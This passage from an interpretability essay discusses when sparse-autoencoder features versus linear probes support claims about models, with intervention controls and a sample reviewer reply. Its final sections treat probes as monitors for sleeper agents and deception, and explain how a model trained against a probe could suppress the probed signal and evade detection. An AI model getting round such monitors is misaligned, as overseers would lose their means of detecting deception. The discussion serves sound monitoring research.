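Marks's view that even a perfect SAE might not beat ordinary probes would be closer to the first row, and Nanda's view that a crisp decomposition should have done better would be closer to the second. Researchers could estimate the disputed number on artificial activations, where they know the true features, by building sparse probes on those features and counting how often they lose to ordinary probes.

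The last column helps check a defense. In the first row, a loss lowers belief by only 8 points, but a win would have raised it by 36. A win would not raise belief if the test had no bearing on the claim. So anyone who would have presented a win as evidence for the dictionary has to accept a loss as some evidence against it.

Weak evidence also accumulates. Five independent losses of the kind in the first row would lower belief from 50 to 18 per cent, about as much as a single loss of the kind in the second row. But real losses are rarely independent. The harmful-intent experiment and the 113-task study shared researchers and a collection of SAEs, so counting them as two independent losses would overstate the evidence.

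The timing of these estimates also matters. After SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, Smith and colleagues wrote that they were much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. This may well be an honest correction, but anyone can decide after a loss that the test was hard. An estimate is therefore more convincing if the researcher wrote it down before the test.

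### Building the defence

A defence should start with a claim narrow enough to test, such as "Suppressing this feature restores correct answers to these questions by changing what these heads attend to." This claim specifies the feature, the effect and the mechanism, whereas "We have found the model's concept of harm" is too vague.

The defender then has to explain how the claim could be true even though the method lost the test. If an ordinary probe failed to find a concept, the label may have been badly chosen, as in Othello-GPT, or the probe may have been applied to the wrong layer. Barez and colleagues say it is inappropriate to conclude from low probe accuracy that a model does not encode a property. If a probe built on learned features lost to an ordinary one, the explanation might be that how well a feature detects a concept does not always match how it influences the output. For example,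 the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes two features that both seem to represent "green" but promote or suppress completely different later features. This kind of defence is possible even against the 113-task study, since Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

So far, the defender has argued only that the claim might survive. They also need to name a result that would refute it, preferably before running the test. The claim about the refusal feature, for example, could be refuted by finding that suppressing the feature on new questions restores no more accuracy than suppressing similar features.

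*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes strict rules for this stage. Researchers may revise a method while developing it, but they should run the final test only once. If the method fails, they may not try another on the same test data, because with enough attempts one will eventually succeed. Eftekharizadeh also holds that a failed intervention shows only that a causal claim is "not established", since the model might use the information in a way the test missed. That is fair for a broad claim that a model uses a concept somehow, but it makes such a claim almost impossible to refute, unlike a claim about a particular feature and route.

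The last step is to run the test with suitable controls. Eftekharizadeh's own experiment shows why. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option, which made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. He then looked for evidence that the models also used this cue when explaining their answers. In the most promising case, he found a direction that predicted the cue very well, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But a new direction, fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. At most 39 per cent of the effect could therefore depend on which option the cue named, whereas he would have attributed all of it to the cue if he had used only the random direction as a control.

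An intervention also needs a control for how much it changes the activation. Zhang and colleagues checked whether their direction mattered only because removing it removed so much of the activation. In one model, removing it lowered spatial accuracy by 15.2 points more than symbolic accuracy. Removing other directions with the same amount of energy produced a difference of −1.9 points. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) likewise recommends matched interventions before assigning a meaning to an attention head, even if the head matters for the behaviour and a probe can decode the concept from it.

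Different interventions can also produce different results. When Ding and Zhang erased one direction from a model's activations, the difference between its predictions for a question and for the same question with cause and effect swapped fell by 96 per cent. Erasing a similar direction taken from nonsense questions reduced the difference by 32 per cent. But pushing activations along the original direction hardly changed the model's yes-or-no answers. They call this a "finite-power null", meaning that the test found no effect at that sample size and intervention strength but does not prove there is none. The direction seems to take part in the computation without controlling the answer, so a defender who had claimed only that it takes part could keep that claim.

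### A sample reply to a reviewer

Imagine a paper that reports a refusal feature like Haiku's in another model. A reviewer objects that SAE probes lose to linear probes at detecting harmful prompts, and concludes that a circuit built on learned features cannot be trusted. The authors could reply as follows (all the results are invented):

> We agree that a linear probe is the better detector. On our prompts it has an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.93 for our feature. We now report both figures and have deleted the sentence that recommended the feature for monitoring. Our main claim is that the feature makes the model answer some questions wrongly by changing what certain attention heads attend to. The detection result does not test this, because a feature can miss many harmful prompts and still affect the answers on prompts where it is active. Our claim would be wrong if suppressing other features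 worked just as well, so we wrote 200 new questions, fixed the steering strength in advance and compared our feature with 50 others, matched for how active they were and how much we changed the activations. With the harmful statement present, the model got 51 per cent of the questions right. Suppressing our feature raised this to 90 per cent, while the best of the 50 others reached 63 per cent. Suppressing our feature only where it influences the heads we identified gave 88 per cent. Subtracting the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts gave 91 per cent, so we no longer describe our method as a better way to restore accuracy. We still think it explains more about how the model reaches the wrong answer.

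The authors give up two claims to keep a third. They would have had to give up the third as well if the other features had restored as much accuracy as theirs. Replying only that "probing is correlational" would have given the reviewer no new reason to accept the circuit.

### When the defence fails

This defence does not work when researchers propose a method for detection. If they recommend SAE features for flagging harmful prompts, and an ordinary probe flags them more reliably, that result counts against their recommendation. They could argue that their detector is easier to inspect or needs fewer labels, but then they need to compare it with baselines on those points too, as the 113-task study did.

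A probing result can also undermine the explanation that comes with a circuit, even if the intervention works, just as the French texts undermined the label "living room". If Haiku's "harm detection" features did not activate on harmful phrases in new questions, steering with them might still change answers, but the explanation for this would need revising.

The defence is also weak if the dictionary has lost the information that the circuit is supposed to explain. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, for example, the SAE lost most of the code-cheating probe's signal. A circuit made of that SAE's features could hardly explain how the model uses the missing information, except by attributing it to the error nodes. So a poor result for a probe on the full reconstruction deserves more attention from circuit researchers than a poor result for a sparse probe, which may only mean that the concept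 is spread over many features.

Finally, a defender can respond to each failure by claiming the method is useful for something else. If SAEs fail at detection, the defender can say they are good for steering, and if they fail at steering, that they are good for discovery. Each move might be reasonable, and there is some evidence that SAEs help with discovery. But the defender should start with less confidence in each new claim, because the earlier failures were evidence about the same dictionaries.

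### Where a probe is enough

Probing sometimes needs defending against the opposite objection, that a probe is untrustworthy because nobody has shown that the model uses the information the probe detects. This objection is often irrelevant to a monitor such as the sleeper-agent detector. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to have many practical uses as monitors that need little compute.

A probe can be more useful when its signal doesn't depend on the model's next word. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Gemma's toxicity score persisted through ablations that changed every next token. A monitor using such a probe could detect a toxic message even when the model's reply is harmless.

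A monitor is supposed to flag the right cases in new data without too many false alarms, so researchers should test whether it does. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and that a probe catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, more than ten for every harmful prompt it catches. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged prompts and how well a simpler filter would do, neither of which can be learned from an ablation experiment.

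A probe that detects no sign of deception may have missed it, so a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Barez and colleagues advise against using probing results to evaluate a model's safety or alignment.

Whether the model uses the information also matters once there is pressure on the model to avoid setting off the probe. In the toy French model from the first section, the probe reads h₂ but the output depends only on h₁. If developers trained that model to avoid setting off the probe, it could keep h₂ at zero on French texts, and the probe would stop detecting French while the output stayed the same. If the probe read h₁ instead, setting h₁ to zero would change the output. Developers who plan to train against a probe therefore need evidence about what the model uses, even if they initially wanted only a detector.
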